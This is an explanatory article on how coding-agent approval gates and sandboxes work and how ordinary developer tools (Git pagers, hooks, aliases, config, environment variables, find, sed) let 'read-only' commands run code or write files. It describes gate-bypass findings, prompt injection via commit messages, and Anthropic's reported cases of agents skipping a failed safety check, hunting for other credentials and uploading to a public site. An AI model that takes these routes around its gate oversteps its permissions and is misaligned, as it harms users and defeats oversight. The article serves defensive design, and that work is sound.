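# Ordinary developer tools as code execution routes for sandboxed AI agents

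## How coding agents run commands and what stands in the way

A coding agent is an AI model that works on software by reading files, editing them and running commands on a computer. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenCode. Much of an agent's work consists of searching source code, listing folders and reading a project's history in Git, the program most developers use to record changes to their files. The tools for this are old and already on nearly every developer's machine. Many of them can do more than read. An option, a settings file or a variable can make a search utility or a Git command start a second program or write a file. Permission to inspect files may therefore amount to permission to run code, and people who design permission schemes for agents disagree about how to deal with that.

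### From a request to a running program

The model only receives and returns text. A separate piece of software, the harness, carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven such systems and defines the harness as everything in an agent except the model, including the loop that alternates between thinking and acting, the tools, the memory and the safety controls. The smallest harness in the sample, mini-SWE-agent, is about 100 lines of Python. It gives the model a single tool, a shell, and its safety controls are little more than limits on steps, time and cost.

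A command line is the text that starts a program. The first word names the program, and the words after it, called arguments, specify the job. In `git log`, Git is the program and `log` is a subcommand that prints the project's history. Further arguments might shorten the output or name a file. Every program also has an environment, which is a set of named values such as the list of folders in which to look for other programs, and a working directory, which is the folder it acts on unless the arguments name another. Both can matter as much as the program name and arguments. Anthropic warns in its guide to sandboxing that a variable set in front of a command can change which program runs, and Git can behave differently from one folder to the next because each project has its own settings.

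To run a command, the model writes it into a structured request for the harness's shell tool. The harness checks the request and passes the command to a shell, usually Bash. The shell replaces variables with their values and wildcards with the names of matching files, finds the program named in the command, and has the operating system start it. The new process runs with the rights of the user who launched the agent, and any process it starts inherits those rights.

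As a result, the program doesn't always receive the words the model wrote. When the user approves Claude Code's actions one by one, it asks before running a Git or `find` command that contains an unquoted wildcard, even if the command otherwise only reads data. Anthropic explains that the wildcard could expand into an option that deletes files.

### The approval gate and its three lists

The approval gate is the part of the harness between the model and the shell that decides whether to run a proposed command, refuse it or send it for review. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a three-list arrangement as common practice among agents that work in a terminal. The gate first checks the command against the deny rules, which are patterns for commands that must never run, and refuses any match. It then checks the allow rules and runs any match without review. It escalates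 all other commands, which means referring them to an evaluator for a decision. The evaluator is normally the user but can also be a reviewing model.

Coding agents check permission rules in different orders, which affects when users are asked to confirm a command. Claude Code lets users write "ask" rules and checks them before the allow rules, so a matching ask rule applies even if a more specific allow rule also matches. Docker's *Permissions*, which documents the company's own agent software, gives the order as deny, allow, ask. Suppose a user allows every Git command but wants to confirm each upload to a shared server. Claude Code would ask for confirmation, but Docker's software would match the broad allow rule first and upload without asking. Docker therefore advises narrowing the allow rule.

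The gate binds the agent because the harness, not the model, enforces it. Anthropic states that prompt instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what the harness permits.

The gate judges a command mostly by its text. Chen and Lin define a deny rule *r* as a function that takes a command *c* and its list of arguments *a* and returns true or false. A deny list blocks the command if at least one of its rules returns true. The definition leaves out the environment, the working directory and what the command will do once it runs; matching, in their words, is "a property of the surface form" of a command. Real gates make up for some of this. Claude Code splits a chain of commands into its parts and requires each part to pass, and it escalates a command that it can't fully parse. When the user approves actions one by one, it also asks before a command that moves to another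 folder and then runs Git there, since Git may execute that folder's hooks, which are programs that Git runs automatically at certain events.

Escalation used to mean asking the user for approval, but that is changing, largely because users approve almost everything they see. Claude Code's interactive sessions now start in auto mode, in which a separate classifier model reviews actions in the user's place. Codex still asks the user by default, but a setting sends these requests to a reviewer that OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes as another Codex agent with a narrower job.

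### Why reading passes without review

Most commands that only inspect things run without escalation. Claude Code has a built-in set that runs without a prompt, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep`, `find`, `diff` and the "read-only forms" of Git. Users can't edit this set, but they can add ask or deny rules on top of it. Mistral Vibe, the French company Mistral's agent, also approves such commands automatically, according to Barbaste and colleagues. In Codex's strictest approval setting, "untrusted", only operations known to be safe reads run automatically.

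Letting an agent run read-only commands without approval is understandable, because the agent has to read a lot before it can make sensible changes, these commands leave nothing to repair, and a user who has to confirm every directory listing soon stops reading the prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts file reads and text searches in the first tier of approved actions, before any review by the classifier, on the grounds that these tools can't modify state.

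A vendor can approve its harness's own file reader in advance because it wrote the reader and knows that it only reads. A general-purpose program such as Git is limited to reading only in some uses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists Git options that redirect output or override configuration among the things that need approval under the "untrusted" setting, because they can change state or start other programs. A vendor that approves "reading" in advance therefore has to decide correctly, for every tool on its list, which invocations count as reading.

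### What a sandbox adds

A sandbox limits the files, network connections and privileges that a process can use, and the operating system or a virtual machine enforces those limits. They apply to what the process tries to do, regardless of how the command was written. Lecture slides from UT Austin distinguish the sandbox ("What can it touch?") from the approval rules ("When must it ask?").

OpenAI's *Sandbox* also explains that if Codex starts Git, a package manager or a test runner, that program runs inside the same boundary. Claude Code's sandbox likewise covers the processes that a shell command starts. If a tool launches a second program that the gate never examined, that program still can't write outside the permitted folders. Approval alone doesn't impose this limit. Anthropic notes that without the sandbox, an approved shell command in Claude Code can write anywhere the user's account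 can.

Vendors also present the sandbox as a way to reduce permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* proposes fixing file and network boundaries in advance so that the agent can work within them without asking permission for each action. How much protection a user has depends heavily on the product, though. The comparison below is based on the July 2026 releases that Barbaste and colleagues examined, with the defaults for Codex and Claude Code taken from the vendors' documentation.

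| Harness | How the gate treats commands | Confinement by the operating system |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | Rules allow, prompt or forbid by the opening words of a command; a reviewing model is optional | Built in, on by default |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Deny, ask and allow rules; a classifier or the user reviews the rest | Available, off by default |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Four modes, from read-only planning to approval of everything | Available on Linux, macOS and Windows |
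| Hermes (Nous Research) | Refuses twelve destructive patterns in every mode and checks for 47 more | None on the user's own machine; containers and remote machines available |
| OpenCode | Allows by default inside the project; asks before reaching outside it | None |
| Pi | No built-in check on commands | None built in; extensions can supply it |

A local Codex session runs inside an enforced sandbox by default, whereas a default Claude Code session relies on the gate and the classifier. Even when Claude Code's sandbox is on, it covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file tools and various helper programs that the harness starts run outside it.

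### One harmless request, step by step

Suppose a user asks Claude Code, "What has changed in this project recently?" The harness sends the question to the model with a description of the available tools. The model could open files one at a time, but instead it proposes `git log` with an option that limits the output to the latest entries, and at this point the command has not run on the user's machine.

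The gate compares the proposed command with its rules. No deny or ask rule matches, and the command belongs to the built-in set of reading commands, so it runs without asking the user. The vendor chose that set, and the user or employer could have added a stricter rule but didn't. If the model had proposed changing to another folder first, a user who approves actions one by one would have had to decide whether to allow it; in auto mode, the classifier would have reviewed it instead.

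The shell then searches the folders listed in the environment for a program named `git` and has the operating system start it. The operating system limits what the process can reach, based on the user's account and the sandbox, if there is one. For example, Codex in its default mode lets commands edit the project but keeps the project's Git directory read-only. Git reads the history and its own settings. These settings come from the machine, the user and the project, and they can name helper programs for Git to start. Neither the user nor the model has looked at them, and they don't appear in the text that the gate approved.

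Finally, the harness collects the output and passes it to the model, which writes a summary. The output contains commit messages, which are short notes developers attach to each change. Any contributor to the project may have written them.

### Two ways trouble starts

Those commit messages can carry prompt injection, which is text written to make an agent that reads it act against its user's wishes. Web pages, bug reports and documentation can carry it equally well. The attacker is an outsider with no access of his own to the machine. Chen and Lin also assume that he knows every rule in the gate and can dictate the commands that the agent proposes. The first assumption is realistic because projects often store the rules in the same public repository as the code. The second means that the model counts as untrusted, however well its makers trained it, and that only the gate can stop a harmful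 command. The user is honest and has asked for something ordinary.

An outsider can also plant files instead of persuasive text, which removes the need to persuade the model. If a project's settings cause a common tool to start a program, even an agent that follows only its user's instructions will start that program when it runs the tool in the project's folder. The model's resistance to injected instructions doesn't help, because nobody has instructed it to do anything unusual. Chen and Lin's framework doesn't really capture this case, because it locates the danger in the command and assumes that whatever passes the gate is executed faithfully. Claude Code's prompt before running Git in a different folder is meant to address this gap.

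Agents can also take dangerous actions without an attacker. Anthropic gives four possible reasons for such actions: prompt injection; overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve; honest mistakes about what an action will affect; and a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, which the company reported it had not seen in practice. Its internal log includes examples of overeagerness. After a safety check failed during a deployment, one agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another hit a login error and began searching settings files and environment variables for other credentials. A third, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), failed to upload a report to an internal drive and turned to a public code-sharing site, until the classifier blocked it. Anthropic chose these cases to illustrate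 its own product, so they show that agents work around obstacles unprompted but not how often they do so.

This setting instead assumes a capable model that means to help. The model may know hundreds of command-line tools better than its user does, and it can learn the gate's rules from refusals. Claude Code returns each denial to the agent with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path and not work around the block. It involves the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. The user is again assumed to be honest, but has typically said less than they meant. For example, deleting branches from the shared server may be wrong if the user meant "clean up old branches" to cover only local copies.

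The programmer and writer Simon Willison, who also separates accidental damage from prompt injection, worries more about prompt injection. There is a fair argument for designing against attackers first, since an attacker who can dictate any command can dictate any that an overeager agent might happen to run. But that argument covers only commands that are harmful no matter who asks for them. Other commands are harmful because they go beyond what the user wanted, and a gate that matches text can't identify these because it has no information about what the user wanted.

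### Three views of the remedy

There are three broad views on how permission schemes should treat ordinary tools that can do more than read. One is that they should list exactly which programs, subcommands and options may run, and refuse or escalate the rest. Another is that they should rely mainly on the sandbox to limit damage, accepting that some command will do something unforeseen. The third is that a person or a reviewing model should judge each doubtful command against what the user asked for.

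Most products combine all three to some degree, and the dispute is over which to rely on most. That depends partly on whether anyone can list the dangerous uses of ordinary tools completely enough for rules to work. For confinement, the問題 is whether a sandbox still protects the user when programs outside it, such as an editor or the user's own terminal, later trust files that the agent has changed. Other considerations are how much work strict controls leave unfinished and how readily agents find other routes by themselves when a rule blocks them, which is largely an empirical question.

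## How tools meant for reading come to run programs or write files

Developers expect their tools to work with one another. Someone comparing two versions of a spreadsheet may need a comparison program that can parse spreadsheets, and a team may want its own checks to run before anyone publishes code. Git allows this by starting other programs, rather than having every feature built in. Derrick Stolee (2022), in *What is Git's Security Boundary?*, a message to his fellow Git developers, calls this "a key extensibility feature" and adds that Git has many ways to do it. Other Unix tools have fewer, but many of the common ones have at least one.

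### Pagers and editors

Running `git log` in a terminal usually starts two programs. Git prints the project's history, which can run to thousands of entries, and a pager shows it one screen at a time.

Git first checks whether its output is going to a terminal. If so, it looks for the name of a pager in its own environment variable, then in its settings, then in an environment variable that many Unix tools share. If it finds none, it uses a default, normally `less`. It starts the pager, sends it the history and waits until the reader quits. Users can also choose a different pager for each subcommand, according to Git's manual.

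No attack is involved here, and few developers would want to do without this feature. But the command named one program and two ran, both with the user's rights, and a gate cannot determine from the text `git log` what the second program will be. King (2017), in *Security of .git/config and .git/hooks*, replies to another Git developer, Jonathan Nieder, who had described how someone could abuse this on a shared computer. The abuser sets a destructive command as a repository's pager, then tells the administrator that Git is producing strange output. When the administrator runs an ordinary inspection command to investigate, Git runs the destructive command with the administrator's rights.

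Git has an option that turns the pager off for one command. Setting Git's pager variable to an empty value, or to `cat`, which only copies text, turns it off for a whole session. Git uses the pager only when writing to a terminal, so a harness that collects output through a pipe avoids it, but one that emulates a terminal does not.

Disabling the pager also removes the features built into it. The synopsis in the `less` manual lists an option that copies the text to a log file and another that reads key assignments from a file. A reader can also open the text in an editor or run a shell command without leaving `less`.

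Git starts an editor when it needs text from the user, such as a commit message. The environment variable `GIT_EDITOR` overrides the general `VISUAL` and `EDITOR` variables, and `GIT_SEQUENCE_EDITOR` sets the editor for the list of steps in an interactive rebase, which rewrites recent history. Commands that only read rarely need an editor, so this matters mostly for gates that also approve commits. An agent can avoid the editor by passing the message as an argument, and a harness can set the editor to a program that does nothing.

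### Options

The agent writes the command, so it controls the options. `find` can run a program on every file it finds, which spares the user from writing a loop, and `sort` can write its result to a file, which lets the user sort a file in place. A gate has the full text of the command, but the meaning of an option depends on the tool. For example, `-o` makes `grep` print only the matching part of a line, but it names an output file in `sort` and a log file in `less`. A gate therefore needs separate rules for each tool it approves, and somebody has to revise them when a new version adds an option.

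Git's general options, which come before the subcommand, are harder to deal with. One sets any configuration value for a single run, so a command that uses it can do whatever Git's settings can do. A variant takes the value from an environment variable. According to Git's manual, this is useful for keeping secrets from other users, who on some systems can read the text of a running command but not its environment. It also keeps the value out of the text that a gate checks. Other general options change the folder where Git looks for its component programs, or the repository it works on and therefore the settings it reads.

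Tools generally have no switch that disables their own powerful options, so the gate has to refuse them. Many tools accept a double dash, after which they treat every word as a file name even if it looks like an option. This helps when a wildcard expands into something that looks like an option. Claude Code prompts the user before running some Git and `find` commands because of this case. But according to GNU's manual, the double dash doesn't really work with `find`.

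### Configuration files

Settings files save users from retyping the same options. According to Git's configuration manual, Git reads the machine's settings first, then the user's, then the repository's, and uses the last value it reads when they conflict. A project's settings therefore override the user's, and anyone who can write to the project's Git directory controls them. Cloning a repository doesn't copy these settings, but extracting an archive that includes the Git directory does.

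Stolee's examples of settings that name a command include the editor, a credential helper that supplies logins for remote servers, and a file monitor, which Git runs before it looks for new or modified files. An older version of Git's documentation describes the file monitor as a command that identifies the files that may have changed, so that Git can skip the rest. Because `git status` has to look for changed files, it may start this second program on a large project where someone has set up a monitor for speed, and the text of the `git status` command is the same whether or not it does.

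A settings file can also include another file depending on conditions such as the repository's location, the current branch's name or a remote server's address. The same command in the same folder may therefore run under different settings after someone switches branches.

Users can set environment variables to make Git skip the machine-wide configuration file and their own, but not the repository's. The Git contributor brian m. carlson wanted a switch that would let a user say "Never honour local config to execute code" and then exempt particular repositories. Git does ignore certain settings in the repository's file and accepts them only from the other two files or the command itself. Git's manual gives the reason that an attacker who controls those sources can already do substantial harm without Git.

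Extending that protection to every setting that can start a program has been difficult. Nieder proposed that Git accept only a list of safe settings from a repository. He pointed to `perf`, Linux's performance analysis tool, which stopped reading a settings file from the current folder. King agreed that listing safe settings is better than listing unsafe ones. But he wrote that there are "really a ton" of settings that can run commands, and that developers who marked them one by one would probably miss some or get a new one wrong. Disabling them all would affect a lot of people. He also suspected that some setting that looked harmless would turn out to give attackers an indirect way to run commands.

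Stolee's plan, five years later, went further. Git would start only the outside programs named in the machine's or the user's settings, plus a list of well-known tools, and a repository could only choose among them. He acknowledged that most of these settings do need to differ between projects, that the plan would abolish the folder where repositories keep their hooks, and that the Git project's commitment to backward compatibility might rule it out. Git now refuses by default to run in a repository that another user owns, but it still runs the commands named in a repository's settings if the user owns that repository.

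### Aliases and hooks

An alias is a user-defined name for a longer Git command, stored in Git's settings. If the definition begins with an exclamation mark, Git treats the rest as a shell command, so an alias can do anything the shell can. People use this to add their own subcommands.

To avoid confusion and trouble in scripts, Git ignores aliases that would hide its existing commands, so nobody can redefine `git log` through an alias. A rule that allows only a fixed list of built-in subcommands is therefore fairly safe from aliases. However, Git lets aliases replace deprecated commands, so a subcommand on the list loses this protection once Git's developers deprecate it. A rule that allows anything beginning with `git` also allows any alias defined in a settings file, and the gate can't determine an alias's effect from its name. Git has no general switch that disables aliases.

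Git hooks are programs that a project attaches to events in Git, often to check code before a commit. By default, Git looks for them in a folder inside the repository's Git directory and, according to its manual on hooks, ignores any file whose permissions don't mark it as executable. Since Git 2.54, released in April 2026, users can also define hooks in Git's settings. Collabora's *Git hooks upgraded* gives an example with two programs that run before every upload: a linter, which looks for likely mistakes in code, and a leak detector. According to Git's page on the feature, one script can now serve many repositories. A hook's setting can name a program or contain a one-line shell script, according to Git's reference for these settings.

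None of this appears in the command that sets off a hook. Most hook events come from commands that change something, such as committing or uploading, so a gate that approves only reading commands avoids most of them. But `git status`, which reports on the project, may also refresh the index, a file where Git keeps track of the project's contents, unless a Git variable is set to prevent this.

A user can disable a hook in the hooks folder by making it non-executable, or can make Git look for hooks in a different folder. For hooks defined in the settings, Git's documentation describes a value that turns one off without deleting it. A harness could switch off every hook before running an agent's commands, which would close the route but also stop the leak detector. An overeager agent, like the one in Anthropic's log that skipped a failed safety check, could turn off a project's hooks for the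 same reason. A gate therefore has to require permission to turn off hooks, at least when the agent is the one doing it.

### Environment variables

A program passes its environment variables to the programs it starts, so a user can set a variable once and have it reach a tool several steps down the chain. This is convenient in scripts.

Git's manual lists dozens of these variables. One sets a program to replace Git's built-in comparison code, and Git runs it on each changed file, passing the locations of the old and new versions. Others set the program that connects to a remote server or the one that asks for a password. Another group turns on tracing, which helps developers find out why Git is slow or failing. If one of these tracing variables is set to an absolute path, Git appends the trace messages to that file, so a command that only displays history can write to disk even if it contains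 no output option. A few variables can supply configuration values, so they can do whatever the settings can.

The user's startup files set some of these variables, and the harness or the program that launched it may set others. If the harness keeps one shell open between commands, an earlier command can set them too. A gate can inspect a variable that the agent writes in front of a command, but a variable set earlier does not appear in the command's text.

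The general remedy is to start each command with a fresh environment containing only a short list of approved variables, as sudo does by default. However, some tools then lose settings they need, such as the address of a company's proxy server. Some tools also have options that turn off specific features. Git's comparison commands accept one option that forbids external comparison programs and another that forbids text conversion, in which a helper turns a file such as a PDF into text before Git compares it. By default, `git diff` uses an external comparison program if someone has configured one, while `git log` does so only on request. Someone writing rules for a gate can easily miss that difference, since both commands can show the changes in a file.

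### What Unix administrators tried

Administrators faced this problem long before coding agents, whenever they wanted to let someone run a few commands without giving them full control of the machine. One answer was the restricted shell. Bash's version stops users from changing folders, sending output to a file or starting a program by its full path, so they can run only what the administrator has placed in the permitted folders.

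The Bash manual advises placing "a few verified commands" there, being particularly careful with any that can open a shell, and clearing variables that change how commands behave, such as the one that names the pager. It also describes containers and similar arrangements as more secure modern ways to restrict a user.

Git includes a restricted shell, `git-shell`, for people who should be able to use a server only for Git. In 2017 its developers fixed a flaw in how it handled repository names. A user could request a repository whose name looked like an option, and `git-shell` would pass the name to a server program that its rules permitted. That program would treat the name as a request for help and open its help page in a pager, which could lead to an ordinary shell. `git-shell` now rejects repository names that begin with a dash.

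The policy file for sudo determines which commands a user may run with someone else's rights, usually the administrator's. If the policy lets a user run a pager as the administrator, any shell the user opens from inside the pager also has the administrator's rights. Sudo's NOEXEC tag prevents a permitted program from starting other programs. ATO Pathways' *Ensure Privileged Escalated Commands Cannot Execute Other Commands* is a security rule that requires the tag. It is rated high severity because users could otherwise run programs with privileges they wouldn't normally have. The tag makes sudo load a small library that replaces the program's usual functions for starting other programs with versions that fail. This doesn't work on programs that contain their own copies of those functions.

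The sudo manual's example applied the restriction to three pagers by name. In *Question on noexec vs pagers & shell escapes*, Michael Lucas (2013) noticed that a user with otherwise broad permissions could copy a pager to a different folder, and the rule would no longer match. He asked whether the only safe design was to restrict every command and exempt the few that need helper programs, such as a program that rebuilds a mail system's address list and the editor for sudo's own policy.

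Lucas's version suits coding agents better than the manual's example because nobody has to identify the dangerous programs in advance. It would still be awkward for Git. If Git can't start other programs, it can show local history but can't fetch changes over an encrypted SSH connection, which a separate program handles. A harness would have to apply the restriction to only some Git commands, which again requires rules about subcommands.

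`less` has a built-in secure mode, which users switch on with an environment variable. It disables shell commands, the editor, log files and key-binding files, among other things. An administrator can also build a copy of `less` that always runs in this mode. The mode protects users only if their pager is `less`. If a repository's settings name another program, Git runs that program instead and the variable has no effect.

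### Catalogs of misusable programs

These features appeal to attackers partly because spreading malware with trusted, preinstalled tools leaves few unfamiliar files behind. It is also often very hard to tell an attacker's actions from an administrator's, as Cotaie, Boros and colleagues explain from their work on Adobe's security team in *Living off the Land (LotL) Classifier Open-Source Project*. Christopher Campbell and Matt Graeber popularized the phrase "living off the land" for this practice in 2013 at DerbyCon, an American security conference, and Keshet, in *What Are LOLBins and How Do Attackers Use Them in Fileless Attacks?*, credits them with coining it.

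In *Survivalism* (2021), Frederick Barr-Smith and colleagues measured how often Windows malware used programs already on the system. They examined several collections, almost 32 million samples in all, and found that on average 9.41% of samples did so. The figure was 26.26% for malware from advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups that pursue chosen targets over long periods. That was more than twice the rate for ordinary criminal malware. The researchers also tested such techniques against ten popular antivirus products and found a general gap in detection. The figures cover Windows malware from before coding agents existed, so they don't indicate how often an agent would do the same, but they do show that attackers, especially skilled ones, found these features useful.

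Two public catalogs appeared in 2018, and each now has hundreds of entries. One of them, LOLBAS, covers Windows. Its introductory page, *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)*, requires each entry to be a file that Microsoft has signed and that has "unexpected" functions beyond its intended use. A program's intended use also counts if the program gets around application whitelisting, a Windows safeguard that lets only approved programs run. A fuller copy of LOLBAS's criteria specifies that the function must also be useful to an advanced attacker or to a red team, meaning testers who play the attacker with the owner's consent.

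An early LOLBAS page allowed programs from any reputable vendor or open-source group. It listed functions such as running code, transferring files, compiling programs, obtaining passwords and watching the user. By September 2018, LOLBAS required programs to be signed by Microsoft.

GTFOBins does a similar job for Unix. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the GTFOBins repository to 21 May 2018 and reproduces its description, a list of programs that "can be used to bypass local security restrictions in misconfigured systems". These restrictions include the restricted shells and sudo policies described above. GTFOBins sorts programs by what people can use them to do, such as open a shell, read or write a file, or move data to another machine. SourceForge's summary mentions `awk`, a language for filtering text, and `tar`, which packs files into archives. Most developers' machines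 have both, and neither needs to contain a bug to be listed.

### What a catalog adds to a permission scheme

Anyone drawing up a list of commands that an agent may run without review can start by looking up each program on it. If a program has an entry, that is good evidence that it can be misused, since somebody has worked out how and written it down. The vendor can use the entries to decide which programs need rules about their options and which to include in tests of the gate.

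A program's listing in GTFOBins isn't a sufficient reason to block it. Blocking every listed program would take away many of the tools that agents use for routine work. Entries also tend to assume that the person running the program can choose its arguments freely. Permitting only two or three exact forms of a command may therefore prevent the misuse, all of which remains possible if a gate checks only the program's name.

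A missing entry is much weaker evidence. Five years after LOLBAS began, the security company Pentera (2023) searched for Windows programs the project had overlooked and found 12. LOLBAS also deliberately excludes programs that lack Microsoft's signature, such as Zoom, Slack and the programming editor PyCharm, though attackers could in theory use these to download and run code, according to Pentera's *The LOL Isn't So Funny When It Bites You in the BAS*. Vendors' own lists of safe commands have had gaps too.

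Catalogs also go out of date. Git settings files could not define hooks until April 2026, so no earlier catalog could have listed that feature. Entries also describe only what a program can do in general, so they don't show what a particular project's settings will make it do.

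## The case for exact rules about commands

A catalog of misusable programs will always have gaps. A gate doesn't need one if exact rules define which commands are harmless and the gate escalates everything else. People who favor this approach think such rules can be written for the commands that agents use to read and search, and they see several advantages over asking a person or a model each time.

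The most obvious advantage of exact rules is speed. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, ran ten models through the same tasks behind different gates. Li's own rule-based gate, ShellPlan, added a median of 1.28 milliseconds per task, while a reviewing model on a remote server added about six seconds.

Rules also produce the same result every time. Cursor's *Run Modes*, part of the manual for a code editor with a built-in agent, recommends a classifier to most users but an allowlist to anyone who wants "deterministic behavior". Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, which announced the classifier, warns that the classifier can wrongly allow or block commands, and advises users who need strict control to stick with the allowlist. An attacker's text might mislead an agent or a model reviewing its work, but it can't change the result of comparing a command with a pattern.

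People can also check a written rule before it takes effect. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, whoever writes a Codex rule can attach examples of commands that it should and shouldn't match. Codex checks the rule against these examples when it loads the file, and a separate command shows which rules apply to a given command and the strictest decision among them. Teams that use Claude Code can keep their permission settings in the project's repository, so colleagues can review rule changes as they would code changes.

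A rule usually fails because of a specific mistake that a developer can correct. *Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026) describes eight ways to make Claude Code run arbitrary commands without approval. Each relied on an error in how the gate filtered or interpreted a command, and Anthropic fixed them all in version 1.0.93. A classifier's mistakes are harder to fix individually, because retraining it may change its other decisions.

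### From program names to parsed commands

The crudest rule compares only the program's name with a list. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, by the software security auditor Trail of Bits, gives a simplified example of a check that approves any of six programs, including `find`, `grep` and `git`. (RCE is remote code execution, or running one's own code on someone else's machine.) According to Trail of Bits, most such agents start programs without a shell, so an attacker can't chain a second command onto an approved one. But many don't check the options passed to the program, and with tools like these, an option may be enough to run the attacker's code.

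A more exact rule includes the subcommand. In Claude Code's rules, a star matches any text, so `git log *` covers only that subcommand. The harness warns at startup about an allow rule with a star before the subcommand, because the star could match a general option that makes Git run another program. The space before a star also matters, because `ls*` matches `lsof`, an unrelated program, while `ls *` doesn't.

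Codex avoids that problem by comparing whole words. Its rules list the words a command must begin with and can give alternatives for any position. A rule that lists a program and its subcommand won't match if an option comes between them. Google's *Policy engine* offers two kinds of rule for Gemini CLI's shell commands. One specifies the command's opening text, and the other uses a regular expression, a pattern for matching text.

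Patterns meant to restrict a command's arguments work less well. Anthropic calls them fragile and cites a rule intended to limit `curl`, a download program, to GitHub addresses. The rule doesn't match if an option comes before the address, if the address begins with `https` instead of `http`, or if the command takes the address from a variable.

Matching raw text can also produce unnecessary prompts. According to runok, an open-source permission tool, Claude Code asked for confirmation of a permitted `git log` command because the agent had put a comment above it. A parser avoids this by turning the text into a tree that omits comments and gives each program call its own branch. The gate can then check every call, including nested ones. Five of the eight agents that Li studied use tree-sitter, a parsing library, with its Bash grammar. The others use a simple tokenizer, a hand-written parser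 or regular expressions. *Tool Permissions* describes similar checks on chained commands in Zed, an editor whose agent supports more than ten shells.

The gate still has to identify the program that a command really runs. Claude Code ignores a fixed set of wrappers, such as `timeout`, which stops a program after a given time, and applies its rules to the program inside. It doesn't do this for `docker exec`, which runs a command inside a container, so a rule that allows `docker exec` with any arguments lets the agent run any command in the container. If the agent sets a variable in front of a command, an allow rule matches only if the variable is one of a few known to be safe, but a deny rule matches regardless of the variable.

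Some commands are too complicated for a harness to split up. Codex splits a script only if it consists of plain words joined by any of four simple operators. If the script contains a redirection, a variable, a wildcard or a loop, Codex treats it as a single call to Bash, so the rules for individual programs don't match it. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, which covers agents in the editor VS Code, warns that the editor's parsers may miss some commands. VS Code also parses zsh and fish scripts as if they were Bash, though the syntax differs.

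### Permissions that users save

Users can also create rules by answering a prompt. Someone who approves a commit may tell the harness not to ask again, and the harness then needs a rule for which later commands to allow. Saving the exact command would hardly help, since the next commit will have a different message, but saving only the word `git` would allow far too many commands.

OpenCode uses a table of about 130 entries to decide how many words identify a command. Barbaste and colleagues describe the table as explicitly the work of a language model. It assigns two words to Git commands and three to `npm run`, which runs a project's scripts. Permanently approving one commit therefore saves a rule that allows `git commit` with any arguments, but not `git push`. According to OpenCode's *Permissions*, a saved rule applies only to the current project and never overrides a deny rule.

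Saving a permission for a subcommand is much narrower than approving a whole program, but it still covers every option of the subcommand. A saved permission for `git diff`, for example, includes the option that writes its output to a file. OpenAI asks users to carefully review any rule that Codex suggests. Claude Code doesn't offer to save a permission if the prompt can't show everything the rule would allow. For a chain of commands, it saves a separate rule for each part that needs one.

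### Handlers with named inputs

In another design, which Trail of Bits calls the facade pattern, the model only fills in named inputs, such as the text to find and the folder to search. A handler written for a specific tool checks these inputs and builds the command. The model shouldn't be able to use an option if the handler has no input for it.

Handlers can still have security flaws. In one product that Trail of Bits tested, the file-search handler added the model's search text to the command without checking it. The search program treated text that looked like an option as an option, which let the testers run code. The company recommends putting a double dash before such input and starting the program without a shell. For a tool like `find`, where the double dash doesn't really work, the handler needs another check, such as rejecting any input that begins with a dash.

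Trail of Bits considers handlers much safer than lists of approved commands, though less safe than a sandbox. Handlers put the checks in one place, and developers can reuse the code. But someone has to write a handler for every tool the agent needs, and a Git handler still runs Git, which reads the repository's settings.

### How current harnesses compare

| Harness | What a rule compares | Which rule wins | If no rule matches |
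|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Text with wildcards, for each part of a chain | Deny, then ask, then allow | Built-in reading commands run; the user or a classifier reviews the rest |
| Codex | Exact opening words, for each part of a simple chain | The strictest | The command stays in the sandbox or needs approval |
| Gemini CLI | Opening text or a regular expression | The highest priority; administrators outrank users | The user decides |
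| OpenCode | Text with wildcards, for each part of a chain | The last match | The user decides, but a default rule allows everything |
| VS Code | Exact names or regular expressions, for each part of a chain | Requiring approval beats granting it | The user decides |
| Zed | Patterns, for each part of a chain | Confirm before allow, in a fixed order | The tool's default applies, then a general one |

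How a tool resolves conflicting rules matters most to whoever has to audit them. In Codex, a new allow rule can't undo an existing prohibition, so an administrator can check the prohibitions without reading everything else. In OpenCode, a later rule can undo an earlier one, and the rules for a particular agent come after the user's general rules, so an auditor has to know the order of the rules as well as their content. OpenCode does let an organization add separate policies that can refuse a command but never permit one.

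Exact rules don't by themselves make a gate dependable, because some don't apply when a user would expect them to. In certain VS Code sessions, the harness can approve read-only and sandboxed commands before it checks the user's rules, so a rule that requires approval has no effect on them. Google warns that Gemini CLI ignores policy files stored in a project. Microsoft calls VS Code's automatic approval of commands a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary", the same phrase Cursor used about its classifier.

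### Why lists of permitted uses are replacing lists of forbidden ones

Forgetting a command is less dangerous in a list of permitted commands than in a list of forbidden ones. If the author forgets to permit a harmless command, the user gets an unnecessary prompt, notices it immediately, and can fix it by adding a rule. But a dangerous command that the author forgot to forbid will run, and perhaps nobody will notice.

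A Claude Code deny rule against `git push` doesn't match if an option comes before `push`. Anthropic acknowledges that such rules cover the form the model usually writes and aren't "a security boundary around the program". They may still help prevent honest mistakes, since a model that isn't trying to evade a rule will probably write the command in the usual way.

A gate can mix the two kinds of list. Before version 1.0.93, Claude Code had a list of approved programs but controlled many of their options by listing forbidden ones. RyotaK found several omissions. For `man`, which displays manual pages, the gate blocked the options that name a pager but not the option that names a program to display HTML. For one Git command, it blocked an option's full name, but Git also accepts abbreviations. And `sed`, a program for editing text, has its own small language with an instruction that runs shell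 commands, so checking options wasn't enough.

Anthropic replaced the blocklist with an allowlist, and RyotaK recommends that others do the same. In *Executes commands without permission*, a user, positron, reported that a July 2025 version of Cursor's agent had deleted a file without authorization. A reply on Cursor's forum pointed to the allowlist and said that Cursor was also deprecating its denylist.

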